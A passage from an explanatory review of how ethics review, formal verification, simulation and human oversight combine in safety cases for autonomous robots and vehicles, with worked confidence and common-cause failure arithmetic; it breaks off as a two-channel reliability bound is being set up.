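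A robot can also apply such rules while it operates. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) translates them into classical logic, so that software can derive the robot's obligations from what it observes. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes how to enforce the rules and their exceptions during operation. Some conflicts appear only in particular situations. In an example from *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026), a patient changes her consent while a system is monitoring her vital signs outdoors. Her new consent forbids the monitoring, but the system's purpose requires it, so the controller gets stuck.

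As with other proofs, the result depends on the sensors. If the care robot mishears "no" as "yes", it can call for help against the person's wishes and still satisfy the verified rule.

### What reviews have changed

The most detailed figures on a review panel come from *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021), which describes the first year of Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review. Researchers who applied to one of the university's AI funding programmes had to describe their project's risks to society and how they would reduce them. They received no money until the panel had finished reviewing their proposal.

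The panel reviewed 41 proposals and asked for further work on 16, including all six large ones. It eventually supported all 41. On 26 of the 35 smaller projects, panellists raised ethical issues that the researchers had not mentioned. In a survey answered by researchers from 23 of those 35 projects, 58% said the process had influenced their design. In interviews, only four of 16 people could name a concrete change, although one had reconsidered the project's central question and put privacy first. Another said the panel's concerns were about data collection, which was already complete.

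Bernstein and colleagues had no measurements from before the review, so they can't tell how much the researchers would have changed without it. Some of the researchers had applied to the programme because it included an ethics review, so they were probably more receptive than most.

*Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of 446 papers that reviewers at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, had flagged for ethics review and that were resubmitted elsewhere after rejection or withdrawal. In 217 of them (49%), the authors had changed nothing related to the concern, and in another 153 (34%) they had mainly changed the wording. Only 76 (17%) contained relevant changes to methods or procedures, such as removing people's identities from data or adding a safety test. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise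 their scores, then dropped them after the rejection.

The 17% may understate the effect of the flags because it leaves out projects that authors abandoned, or overstate it because some authors may have made the changes for other reasons. Stanford's 58% is what researchers reported about themselves, whereas the 17% comes from comparing papers, so the difference may not be due to Stanford's earlier review and its control over the money. Nishi and colleagues recommend earlier review and want authors to disclose previous ethics flags when they resubmit.

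Neither study measured whether the reviews prevented any harm, and both concern research projects, not products in use. If 10% of unreviewed projects caused serious harm and review halved that figure, a randomized trial would need about 435 reviewed projects and 435 unreviewed ones, all followed for years, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### Objections to ethics review

Critics say that ethical principles are too vague to test. Munn, for example, calls AI principles meaningless, isolated from engineering practice and toothless. Porter and colleagues reply that PRAISE defines its terms and includes a step for settling conflicts between principles, and that regulators increasingly draw on ethical frameworks. The care robot's rules answer the charge of vagueness better, because a computer found specific faults in them. But the computer checked agreement, which is only a stand-in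 for autonomy, since a confused or frightened person may agree to anything. A safety case should therefore claim only that the robot follows the rule, not that it respects autonomy.

A panel also depends on what developers tell it. In the early rounds at Stanford, researchers often named a risk, then argued it was unlikely. Bernstein and colleagues changed the form to require a plan for reducing each risk. This made the statements more useful but did not ensure they were true. The delivery company's panel had the same weakness when it accepted the stopping distance in its briefing paper. It could ask for the original test report and bring in its own engineer, though this would cost more and take longer.

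An ethics panel that supports all 41 proposals might be improving every project or approving anything. Bernstein and colleagues say that the aim is to improve projects and that rejection is a last resort. A panel is useful if it obtains changes, and a certificate of approval adds very little, so the delivery company's safety case should cite the panel's conditions and evidence that the vehicles meet them.

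Disagreement over values is harder to answer. Spiekermann and Winkler describe how two voice assistants replied in 2017 when a user said she was sad. Amazon's Alexa said it wished it had arms to cuddle her, while the Russian Yandex assistant replied that nobody had said life was fun. Some people would prefer comfort and others toughness, and no test can show that either reply is a fault. Calinescu and colleagues accept that such disagreements may end a project, and count cancellation as a good outcome if the alternative is a robot that violates people's norms. Porter and colleagues hope to reach agreement through negotiation, with an independent person such as an ethicist to stop the richest and most powerful participants from dominating. Somebody still has to decide which objections are reasonable. If a group continues to object, the safety case should at least record its objection as a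 defeater and name the person who decided to go ahead.

### Why a review has no failure rate

Engineers can estimate an emergency brake's probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that it fails when needed, by counting how often it was needed and how often it failed. An ethics panel's mistakes are much harder to count. If one panel allows an autonomous vehicle to drive past a school and another refuses, a year without an accident doesn't show that the first panel was right, because the risk may still have been unfair to the children. *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2020) lists the difficulty of measuring how ethical a system is among the field's main challenges.

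The company could plant errors in briefing papers and count how many the panel notices, much as it might insert recorded near misses into a supervisor's video feed. This would measure how carefully the members read, but not how well they judge what is fair, so nobody should multiply the brakes' probability of failure on demand by a figure for the ethics panel to claim that the vehicle is safer.

### Who is expected on the road

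A panel can still find a mistake that the other layers share. Suppose the delivery company filmed its several weeks of street video in August, when the school was closed. It used the video to train the vision software, choose the pedestrians in its simulator, and show supervisors what a normal day looks like. None of this material includes thirty children crossing together or a five-year-old crouching to pick up a glove.

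Suppose a company bases its simulated pedestrians on street footage filmed in August, when schools are closed, so its tests include few schoolchildren. The formal proof wouldn't help if the sensors missed a child, because it applies only when they report a person. Running more simulated trips would only add more August pedestrians. A human supervisor might recognise the danger, but she couldn't stop the vehicle in time if a child were ten metres away. A parent on the ethics review panel would see the problem on learning the filming dates. The company would then have to film again during term and repeat much of its testing.

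Porter and colleagues raise a similar concern about their robotaxi, which might harm pedestrians if its training data did not represent local residents. Outsiders seem to be good at noticing this kind of gap. At Stanford, the issue panellists added most often was harm to particular groups, which they raised on 11 of the 35 smaller projects.

The parent helps because she knows things about the street that the engineers don't. A panel of engineers who had read only the company's briefing paper would probably have made the same assumptions about pedestrians as everyone else. She may also know that leaves cover the road outside the school every November, but she would have no reason to mention them unless told that the company had tested the brakes on a dry track.

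## How published safety cases combine the layers

The parent on the delivery company's ethics panel knows about the leaves, and the engineers know about the brake test. The company will connect these facts only if its safety case shows each group what the other has assumed.

### Cross-checking and handover

Two layers can cross-check each other by testing the same claim in different ways. The delivery company does this when it proves that the vehicle stops within ten metres and then measures the stopping distance on a track. If the two results disagree, at least one of them is wrong. In a handover, one layer covers what another leaves out. The company's proof begins when the sensors report a person, so simulation has to show that the sensors do report people.

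Cross-checking fails when both layers contain the same mistake, such as a braking figure that holds only on a dry road. A handover fails when the people responsible for each layer assume someone else has covered the gap. The company's proof and simulation claims cover only people at least ten metres ahead. A child who steps out eight metres ahead falls outside both claims, and the supervisor can't react in time. From 30 km/h the vehicle needs 9.1 metres to stop on a dry road, so it would hit her at about 14 km/h. From 20 km/h it would stop in 5.0 metres. The ethics panel could ask the company to reduce the vehicle's speed, but only if someone tells the panel about the gap.

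### York's eight stages

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), from the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, sets out an eight-stage procedure for assembling a safety case. Developers end each stage by filling in an argument pattern, a template in Goal Structuring Notation, with the details of their own system. They may return to an earlier stage because of what they discover at a later one.

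Developers start with the operating context. They list what the machine does by itself and what people do for it, then describe the conditions and scenarios the machine will meet. For a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area, SACE recommends listing children and adults separately. For an office robot, the description should include what the walls are made of, because some sensors can't detect translucent ones. The delivery company would have to notice at this stage that "light rain" covers both wet asphalt and wet leaves. Too much detail, however, produces more combinations than anyone can analyse.

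The second stage identifies hazards by examining the machine's decisions. For each decision, engineers ask what is really there, what the machine detects, and what it might do. If a child is in the delivery vehicle's path and the vehicle detects her, driving on is dangerous and braking is safe. If it doesn't detect her, it will probably drive on. If it detects a child who isn't there, it could stop suddenly and be hit by the car behind. Engineers also consider what could make each outcome worse. In one SACE example, a wet floor weakens a robot's brakes. Considering such conditions could lead the company to identify leaves as a hazard if it missed them earlier.

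In the third stage, developers write a "safe operating concept". It defines "sufficiently safe" and sets requirements for the behaviour of the whole machine, including any tighter limits that apply when something goes wrong. For example, a shuttle that loses its long-range sensors might carry its passengers to a safe place at low speed. One of SACE's sample requirements is that a car keep enough distance to react if the car in front brakes suddenly. SACE refers engineers to Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' formula for calculating this distance, and requires them to validate the assumptions about brakes and friction and record them in the safety case.

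Stages four, five and six repeat at each level of the design, from the whole machine down to its components. Engineers divide each requirement among the parts, design the parts, and look for new failures that the design could cause. Suppose the delivery vehicle must stop for anyone who steps out ten metres ahead. At 30 km/h it needs 9.1 metres to stop and covers the other 0.9 metres in about 0.1 seconds, so the cameras and software together have only that long to detect the person. The proof doesn't show this limit because it starts when the sensors report the person.

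Engineers can look for possible failures by applying guide words to each component. With "less", they might consider a camera detecting fewer people than are present, and with "erroneous but credible", they look for information that is wrong but plausible. In one SACE example, a shuttle's cameras work badly in strong, low sunlight, so the shuttle might drive too close to the footpath. Engineers can then change the design, add a requirement or restrict where the shuttle operates.

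The seventh stage deals with operation outside the intended conditions. The machine has to detect that it is leaving them, make the transition safely, and reduce the risk once it is outside. Detection often relies on an indirect measurement. For example, a car might use the rainfall that triggers its fast wipers as the limit for driving itself. The delivery vehicle couldn't rely on a rain sensor, because leaves stay wet after the rain stops.

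If a person is meant to take control, the developers must show that she can do so safely. Hawkins and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers needed about 35 seconds to stabilise a car's steering. At 30 km/h, a vehicle travels almost 300 metres in that time.

In the last stage, developers verify the machine by testing (including simulation), formal verification or both. SACE advises developers to use formal methods with caution and to combine them with testing. Its argument pattern for a proof requires them to argue that the proof succeeded, that the property they proved captures the intent of the safety requirement, that the mathematical model represents the real machine and its surroundings, and that they carried out the analysis in a trustworthy way. For tests, they must argue that the machine passed, that they ran enough tests, and that the test platform was realistic.

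The completed argument has two main branches, one for operation inside the intended conditions and one for operation outside them. Black squares on the diagram mark where the developers must add a separate argument for confidence, for example to show that their list of hazards is complete.

### Where each layer enters

| Layer | Where it enters SACE | What it needs | What other layers can use |
|---|---|---|---|
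| Ethics review | Before stage 3, through the definition of "sufficiently safe" | Estimates of who would bear which risks | Limits that engineers turn into safety requirements |
| Formal verification | Stage 8 | Precise requirements and measured values, such as braking | A list of assumptions to test |
| Simulation | Checks on scenarios, hazards and requirements in stages 1 to 3; tests in stages 7 and 8 | Scenarios, pass rules and measurements of the real machine | Failures that become new hazards or requirements |
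| Human oversight | Division of duties in stage 1; taking control in stage 7 | Enough information and time to act | Response times that limit speed and place of use |

SACE leaves ethics to separate guidance and takes the definition of "sufficiently safe" as given. That definition can be hard to agree on. Britain's Law Commission asked the public whether a self-driving car should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who causes no accidents through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. No option won a majority. SACE also points out that the engineers who judge a car's risk acceptable are often not the people who bear that risk, so the engineers should record and communicate the basis for their judgement.

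Because the definition comes from outside the eight stages, the delivery company has to arrange for itself how to send later results back to the panel. If a tester finds that the vehicle can't stop within ten metres on wet leaves, under SACE the engineers would go back to their requirements, but the panel should also reconsider its decision to accept 30 km/h.

Under SACE, developers should look for common-cause failures in the machine and explain how their verification activities work together. Neither duty specifically covers an assumption that the proof shares with the simulator or the supervisors' manual. The company could record each layer's assumption about the brakes as a stopping distance in metres, so that a reviewer could see at once that the layers all rely on the same figure.

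SACE refers developers to separate York guidance on machine learning for the further evidence that learned components need. Barker, Groom and Hussain (2025) propose another source of such evidence for ships in *A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy*. They extend IEC 61508, the general standard behind safety integrity levels, with a 2024 technical report on AI. In that report, Class 1 covers AI that can be assured with existing standards, for example a fixed set of expert rules, while Class 2 covers AI that needs additional methods, for example learned perception. Barker and colleagues intend the results as evidence within a ship's overall safety case.

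### A robot that passes table legs

*A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (2016) is the clearest example of deliberate cross-checking. It concerns BERT 2, a robot at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory that helps a person assemble a table by handing them the legs. The robot should let go of a leg only when the person's gaze, hand position and hand pressure are all right.

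The researchers used the probabilistic model checker PRISM, the robot simulator Gazebo, and experiments with the physical robot. They first compared PRISM's and Gazebo's results for how often the robot passes the leg successfully. They wanted to learn as much as possible about the system and their own modelling assumptions before running physical experiments. They would then use the results to decide what to do next, including whether to refine the models and tests.

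Suppose, using made-up numbers, that PRISM calculates a 98% success rate, but the robot succeeds in only 450 of 500 simulated attempts, or 90%. Chance can't plausibly explain a difference that large. The engineers look through the 50 failures and find that in most of them the person glanced away just before taking the leg. The PRISM model checks her gaze only at the start, so the engineers correct the model, which then also gives about 90%.

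The engineers can't yet treat this agreement as independent confirmation, because they changed one model after seeing the other's result. They also don't know whether real people glance away as often as simulated ones, so they run 20 physical trials. If the true success rate were 90%, the robot would succeed 14 times or fewer in only about 1% of such experiments. A result of 14 would suggest that both models leave something out, perhaps a pressure sensor's slow response.

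The researchers limited the study to a typical case in which the person is familiar with the robot and intends to complete the task. Even if all three methods agreed perfectly about a cooperative, experienced user, they would not show what happens when a new employee grabs the leg too early. A safety case for a factory would need other evidence or a training rule to cover newcomers and distracted workers.

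### A robot in a nuclear store

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) combines two kinds of formal verification for an illustrative inspection robot. The robot visits four points in a nuclear storage facility in a fixed order and measures radiation at each. It must stay out of forbidden zones and end its mission if the battery runs low.

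Software called the safety wrapper sits between the motors and the person or system giving commands. It has three modes. In Patrol mode, the robot travels at full speed. If radiation exceeds a first threshold, the wrapper switches to Caution mode and slows the robot. Above a second threshold, it switches to Emergency Retrieval mode, in which the robot stops and waits for people to recover it.

Abeywickrama and colleagues described the wrapper in RoboChart, a language for modelling robots, and checked it with the model checker FDR4. The untimed check covered 209 states and showed that the wrapper never gets stuck and always behaves the same way in the same circumstances. They also checked the order of the visits, the speed after each radiation reading, and the blocking of commands in the two more dangerous modes.

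RoboChart and FDR4 don't account for chance, so the researchers used PRISM for that. Its model includes the probability of straying into a forbidden zone, random radiation readings and battery use. The researchers defined 17 properties, such as the probability of completing the mission and the expected number of exposures to high radiation. They also cross-checked a few claims using both FDR4 and PRISM, including that the wrapper blocks an operator's commands outside Patrol mode.

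Researchers have partly automated the link between these results and the safety case. When an engineer saves a changed PRISM property, a tool reruns the analysis and rebuilds part of the argument in Goal Structuring Notation. Each property becomes a claim, with its formula as context and the result as evidence. Engineers still link the RoboChart results by hand.

This prevents copying errors and keeps the diagram up to date, but a person still has to check what each formula means. One property is supposed to guarantee that the robot always enters Caution mode when radiation reaches the warning level. The published formula instead requires that, at some point, the robot is certain to be in Caution mode while radiation is at the warning level. A robot that ignored the first warning and reacted to the second would satisfy this formula. The formula would also wrongly fail a robot in a store without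 any radiation. The tool would put either result into the argument without detecting the mismatch. RoboChart has a separate check that the right speed command follows each reading, which covers much of the gap. SACE addresses the same problem by requiring an argument that every formal property captures the intent of its safety requirement.

Abeywickrama and colleagues also designed two later phases, for monitoring the robot in service and for updating the safety case after changes, but they built only the design-time phase. In the full design, an engineer could set a minimum confidence for a claim, such as 0.95, and the system would reopen the claim if confidence fell below that. It would also record the cost of replacing each piece of evidence, so engineers could decide what to repeat first. Without these phases, nothing alerts the engineers if radiation spikes are more common than the PRISM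 model assumes.

One layer may also have to restrict another. The robot's wrapper ignores the operator in Caution and Emergency Retrieval modes so that she can't override it unsafely. SACE describes the same danger, in which a person misunderstands what a machine is doing and takes control while it is behaving safely. But the restriction also stops the operator from driving the robot out when a faulty sensor reports too much radiation, even if she knows the reading is wrong.

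### Catching debris and flying in mines

In the space-debris study, tests on a physical testbed revealed limits that had not appeared in simulation. Farrell and colleagues explain that the researchers were analysing existing software. The software uses a camera to choose a point on a piece of debris, then grasps the debris with a robotic arm and draws it in without a collision. The requirements covered each step, from producing a valid 3D image to touching the object in the right place with the right force.

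The researchers modelled the hardware and software and wrote the requirements in a tool called FRET. They checked the design with Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and built runtime monitors with ROSMonitoring to cover what the proof left out. They then cross-checked the same requirements in simulation and on a testbed.

A simulation and a testbed might disagree about how hard a gripper squeezes. A simulated gripper can apply exactly the force its controller commands, however small, but a real motor may be unable to apply so little force, and the gripper could squeeze too hard even when the command is correct. Engineers could respond by fitting a different motor, changing the requirement or excluding fragile objects.

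The proof and the monitors used the same 20 requirements, so a mistake in a requirement could go undetected by both. For example, if the permitted force were too high for a fragile solar panel, the proof could succeed and the monitors could raise no alarm while the gripper broke the panel. Someone who knows the debris would have to check the force limit.

In a project on drones that inspect underground mines, the drone had to be able to take over from people. GPS doesn't work underground and the drone may lose its signal, so it must be able to retrace its path and land by itself. Farrell and colleagues describe how the project's engineers analysed the hazards, wrote safety requirements, and tested the drone in a laboratory and in a simulator that includes the mine and people in it. The engineers also looked for dependent failures, in which one fault leads to another or two have the same cause.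 This matters for the return flight because dust that blocks the cameras could make the drone stop its inspection and also prevent it from finding its way back.

### Three proposals for the whole argument

Fisher and colleagues divide an autonomous system's decisions into three levels. Reactions are fast adjustments, like those of an autopilot. Rules cover normal situations, as the rules of the air do for pilots. Principles guide the system when the rules don't fit, as good airmanship guides a pilot in an emergency. For the delivery vehicle, braking smoothly would be a reaction and stopping at a red light would follow a rule. Crossing a solid line to let an ambulance pass would require principles.

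To match methods to decisions, Fisher and colleagues suggest starting with how society licenses people to do the same job. Engineers can assess physical skills in simulation. To assess knowledge of the rules, they can run scenarios or prove that the system follows the rules. A written test would not be enough, because a program could memorise the answers without being able to apply them. Engineers can also check the system's order of priorities if the software represents it explicitly. For example, the priorities should lead a drone that is about to crash to warn air traffic control and enter forbidden airspace over empty land rather than obey the boundary and fall on a town.

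The requirements also have to state how much work the system must do. Otherwise, an air traffic control system could keep all aircraft apart by grounding them. Fisher and colleagues therefore want specifications to include a minimum level of traffic.

The three levels are kinds of decision, and all of them can depend on the same incorrect assumption. If a delivery vehicle overestimates how well its brakes work, it may react too late, break the rule on following distance, and choose the wrong response in an emergency.

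*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025; cited in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026) joins ethics, system safety and machine learning in one argument. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. SACE relies on an outside definition of "sufficiently safe", which a combined argument like this could supply. An ethical argument such as PRAISE could define and justify acceptable risk, SACE could show that the machine stays within it, and the machine learning guidance could cover the trained components. The delivery company would still have to gather evidence for each part, including a braking test on leaves.

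*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* organises the argument by stages of development. It uses Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for writing safety cases, in which authors look for defeaters (reasons the argument might be wrong). The template replaces the top claim, that the vehicle is acceptably safe, with the claim that it meets all its requirements. A side claim that the requirements are complete and correct supports this replacement.

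The template then divides the work into writing requirements, testing, and monitoring after release, and splits these into 15 activities. For each activity, developers have to justify the people, tools, methods, materials and working environment, and show how they measured the quality of each. That gives ten parts per activity and at least 150 in total, not counting defeaters. The researchers created 15 spreadsheets to manage them.

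The researchers, one of whom works at the British company Wayve, applied parts of the template to Wayve's AV2.0 driving system, in which a single neural network performs all the driving tasks. The published examples cover the documents used for requirements, the people who carry out tests, and the methods for monitoring vehicles after release. The evidence about test staff consists of their CVs and a check that they are suitably qualified and experienced, which doesn't show whether anyone can supervise the vehicle on the road. The researchers acknowledge that their present quality criteria, which involve no numerical measurement, are not enough for complex evidence.

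A long template makes it harder to forget an activity, but it can also spread a shared assumption across several sections. The delivery company's braking figure might appear under requirements materials, test setup tools, and monitoring methods. Three qualified reviewers could each approve a spreadsheet containing the figure without asking where it came from. A defeater about wet roads would help only if the company attached it to every part that uses the figure.

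The argument depends especially heavily on the side claim about requirements. A vehicle can meet every requirement and still hit a child who steps out eight metres ahead if nobody wrote a requirement to cover that case. An ethics panel could ask which people and harms the requirements omit, but the template doesn't include such a panel.

### Which layers are missing

| Case | Formal verification | Simulation | Human oversight | Ethics review |
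|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table-leg robot | Yes | Yes, plus physical trials | No; the person is the robot's partner | No |
| Nuclear inspection robot | Yes, by two methods | No | Only rules for blocking the operator | No |
| Debris-grasping arm | Yes, plus runtime monitors | Yes, plus a physical testbed | No | No |
| Wayve's AV2.0, in part | No | Listed as a method for retesting after changes | No; only the competence of staff | No |

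None of these cases contains all four layers. The researchers mostly set out to demonstrate a method, so a missing layer isn't necessarily a fault in their work. The cases provide good evidence about how proof, simulation and physical tests can be used to correct one another, but because of the missing layers they provide very little about how any of these works with a supervisor or an ethics panel.

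The nuclear robot shows what adding the missing layers would involve. Engineers could use simulation and physical tests to measure how often its radiation sensor gives false alarms, then measure how long a recovery team needs to reach the robot after it stops. If a worker has to enter the store to retrieve it, the emergency mode keeps the robot from travelling further through high radiation but exposes the worker to some of that radiation. An ethics panel that included the recovery team might ask for a robot that can drive itself out. The engineers would then have to change the rule that Emergency Retrieval mode always stops the robot, and repeat the proofs that depend on that rule.

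## How much confidence combined layers can give

When two methods agree, as proof and simulation might for the robot that hands over table legs, people have more reason to believe the result. How much more depends on whether both methods could be wrong for the same reason. The arithmetic is simplest for equipment that either works or fails.

Suppose the delivery vehicle's main driving software and a separate emergency system can each stop it in an emergency. Each fails once in 100 demands. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 demands (0.01 × 0.01).

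Now suppose that once in 1,000 demands the road is so slippery that neither system can stop the vehicle in time. Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, a study of protection at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, gives a simple formula for this:

P(both fail) = q_cc + (1 − q_cc) q₁q₂

Here q_cc is the chance that a common cause defeats both systems, and q₁ and q₂ are the chances that each fails when the common cause is absent. The chance that both fail is 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.0001, or about 11 in 10,000, eleven times the figure for independent failures. The table shows what the company would gain from different improvements.

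| Change | Both fail, per 10,000 demands |
|---|---|
| None | 11 |
| Make each system ten times as reliable | 10 |
| Add a third system that fails once in 100 demands and uses the same tyres | 10 |
| Make the common cause ten times rarer | 2 |

Sakharov calls the formula illustrative. Real systems may share a sensor, a power supply, a piece of software or a maintenance procedure, and each adds a common cause of failure. Using different technologies doesn't always remove these shared dependencies. At the collider, several monitoring systems that measure different things may all rely on the same equipment to dump the beam, much as the vehicle's two braking systems rely on the same tyres.

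### Doubt about an argument

A particular vehicle has only one safety case, which is either right or wrong, so engineers can't count how often it is wrong the way they count brake failures. Assessors therefore use probability to express how strongly they believe a claim. An assessor who is 90% confident in a claim has 10% doubt.

Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, worked out how confidence in a claim changes when two arguments support it. Engineers call this a multi-legged argument, in which each leg has its own evidence and assumptions. One leg in their paper is a test of 4,603 demands without a failure. If the tests represent real use, this gives 99% confidence that the system fails less than once in 1,000 demands. An assessor with 1% doubt about whether the tests represent real use has about 2% doubt in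 total. Further testing can reduce only the statistical part of that doubt, so it cannot bring the total below 1%.

A second leg of evidence can raise confidence in a claim. Suppose testing would give an assessor 90% confidence in the claim if its assumption held, and she is 90% confident that it does. Bloomfield and Littlewood cautiously treat the claim as false whenever the assumption is false, so her confidence from testing alone is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. She also has a proof that would make the claim certain if its specification were right, and she is 90% confident that it is. If the two assumptions are independent, her remaining doubt is 0.19 × 0.10, or 0.019, and her confidence rises to 98.1%. If the assumptions are always false together, the same method gives 90%, the same as the proof alone.

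Bloomfield and Littlewood think it is unreasonable to assume independence here. An assessor who learned that the tests did not represent real use would probably doubt the specification too, since both mistakes suggest that the developers don't understand how people will use the system. They also cite a study which found that physicists were overconfident for more than a century about how accurately they had measured constants such as the speed of light, even though many people around the world worked on the problem.

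### Rules for combining confidence

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) observe in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* that two pieces of support can relate to a claim in different ways, and that each way needs its own rule for calculating confidence. The table applies the main rules to items that deserve 95% and 90% confidence.

| How the items support the claim | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
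| Both address the same doubts, and may be wrong independently | 1 − (doubt × doubt) | 99.5% |
| Both address the same doubts, but nobody knows how their errors are related | At least the higher confidence | At least 95% |
| The claim needs both to be true, and they are independent | Confidence × confidence | 85.5% |
| The claim needs both to be true, but nobody knows how they are related | At least 1 − (doubt + doubt) | At least 85% |
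| Each covers half of the risk | Average | 92.5% |

The rule in the top row multiplies the doubts together. The two "at least" rules are Fréchet bounds, which limit a combined probability no matter how the items are related.

A cross-check between layers calls for one of the top two rules, but a handover needs confidence in both parts. If an assessor is 95% confident that the delivery vehicle's sensors report everyone ten metres ahead, and 90% confident that the vehicle then stops, she can be only 85.5% confident that it does both. Confidence falls quickly in longer chains. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a plan for taking a dangerous AI function out of service within a week of a new kind of cyberattack. Somebody must detect the attack, revise the safety case and take the system offline. Earlier researchers had put their confidence in these steps at 48%, 81% and 56%, which multiply to about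 22%.

Multiplying the layers' doubts gives the highest combined confidence, so the conditions for doing so matter most. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this with the claim that a program contains no unreachable code, meaning instructions that should never run but might after a fault. Testing gives 95% confidence in the claim, and static analysis, which examines the code without running it, gives 90%. If there are 1,000 equally likely possibilities for what the program is like, testing leaves 50 in which the claim may be false, and static analysis leaves 100. If the two sets are unrelated, a tenth of the 50 are also among the 100, so five possibilities remain and confidence is 99.5%. If all 50 are among the 100, then 50 remain and confidence stays at the 95% that testing gave.

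The developer therefore needs a further claim that the two methods are diverse enough, and Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the result by the confidence in that claim. With 90% confidence in diversity, the combined confidence falls from 99.5% to about 89.5%. They conclude that diversity adds little when the assessor isn't sure of it. But 89.5% is lower than the 95% from testing alone, so a developer who adds a second method has to claim less than before. Under this rule, the second method raises confidence only if the assessor is more than about 95.5% sure that the methods are diverse.

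This happens because multiplying by 90% gives the claim no chance of being true in the remaining 10% of cases. But if the analysis merely duplicated the testing, the developer would still have the testing. If the testing still justified 95% confidence, the total would be 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%. This may be too high, because discovering a shared mistake can undermine both methods. For example, if the engineers tested and analysed the wrong version of the program, neither result supports the claim. The Fréchet bound of 95% doesn't depend on how different the methods are, but it does depend on the original 95% being right. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest trying several rules when nobody knows how the methods are related, and investigating further if the answers differ enough to matter.

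The common-cause formula also applies to doubts. The delivery company's proof and simulation both support the claim that the vehicle stops for a person ten metres ahead. Suppose an assessor has 10% doubt about each, and half of that doubt concerns the braking figure they share. There is then a 5% chance that the braking figure is wrong and neither result supports the claim. If the figure is right, she still has about 5.3% doubt about each result, and these doubts multiply to about 0.3%. Her total doubt is therefore about 5.3%, and her confidence is 94.7%, compared with the 99% she would get by multiplying the two original doubts.

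Her confidence would stay below 95% no matter how many more proofs and simulations used the same braking figure. If a braking test on wet leaves confirmed the figure, it would rise to about 99.7%. On the streets in this example, though, the test would show that the figure was wrong.

### When a successful proof lowers confidence

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, studied a proof and a test of the same software with a Bayesian belief network. This is a diagram in which arrows join uncertain quantities, and a table for each quantity shows how its probabilities depend on the quantities that point to it. The claim is that the software fails less than once in 1,000 demands. Five quantities matter:

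- The specification may be right or wrong.
- The test oracle, which decides whether each test passed, may also be right or wrong, and this can depend on the specification.
- The software has an unknown probability of failure on demand, which tends to be higher if the specification is wrong.
- The verification result depends on the specification and the software.
- The test result depends on the oracle and the software.

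Littlewood and Wright pessimistically assumed in their model that any software passes verification if the specification is wrong, and passes testing if the oracle is wrong.

In one example, a successful proof alone leaves a doubt of 0.12, and so do 4,602 tests without a failure. Together they leave 0.045, which is a large improvement but still higher than the 0.014 obtained by multiplying the two doubts.

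The beliefs in this example are also favourable. The assessor gives the specification a 35% chance of being wrong and the oracle a 50% chance, but she thinks there is only a 10% chance that both are wrong. If the two errors were independent, that chance would be 17.5%. If she put the chance of both being wrong at 25% and kept her other beliefs, the formula would leave a doubt of about 0.09. In another example, mistakes in the specification and the oracle tend to occur together. Testing alone leaves a doubt of 0.074, and adding a successful proof reduces it only to 0.062.

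Littlewood and Wright also found a case in which a successful proof makes things worse:

| Evidence | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 0.8001 |
| Successful proof | 0.9659 |
| 10,006 tests without a failure | 0.9996 |
| Both | 0.9671 |

The assessor in this case is almost certain that the specification is right. But she gives the software less than a 1% chance of being free of faults, and she believes that faulty software almost never passes verification against a correct specification, so she expects verification to fail. If it succeeds, the software may be free of faults, or the specification may be wrong, in which case any software would have passed. Given her beliefs, a pass is more than 100 times as likely if the specification is wrong as if it is right.

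Her doubt about the specification rises from 0.04% after the tests alone to 3.7% after the proof as well. A wrong specification would probably mean a wrong oracle, so she also has less reason to trust the 10,006 tests. Similarly, a teacher might wonder whether the answers had leaked if a weak student got full marks in a very hard exam.

Littlewood and Wright do not claim that real experts would hold such beliefs. They say that some of the figures look unrealistic and that their pessimistic assumptions may contribute to the effect. They also looked for the reverse case, in which successful tests lower the confidence a proof has given, and found none. But they had not expected the effect when they built the model, and they warn that people who only feed numbers into such a network could easily trust answers they would reject if they understood the cause.

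An engineer who gets a surprisingly easy proof can deliberately damage the program and verify it again, as Fonseca and colleagues did, to check that the verification can fail. If the verifier rejects the damaged versions, the easy proof is much less likely to be the result of a wrong specification that accepts any program. Checking the specification before testing can also help. In a similar network with invented probabilities, Bloomfield and Rushby calculated that an incorrect system would pass its tests 33% of the time. This fell to 13% when they required strong evidence beforehand that engineers could test the specification properly.

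### A simple channel that may be perfect

Engineers can't multiply the failure rates of two programs to find how often both will fail, because a demand that is difficult for one is often difficult for the other. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) gives a way to avoid this problem when one of the programs is very simple.

The idea came from Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to plausibly claim that it had no faults. It was required to have a probability of failure on demand of no more than one in 1,000. The secondary system is much simpler and uses no software. An assessor might reasonably believe that its design has no faults that could ever prevent a shutdown. Littlewood and Rushby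 call a system without such faults "perfect", and they ask how likely the secondary system is to be imperfect instead of how often it fails.

Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and p_B the probability that B is imperfect. The bound follows in three steps:

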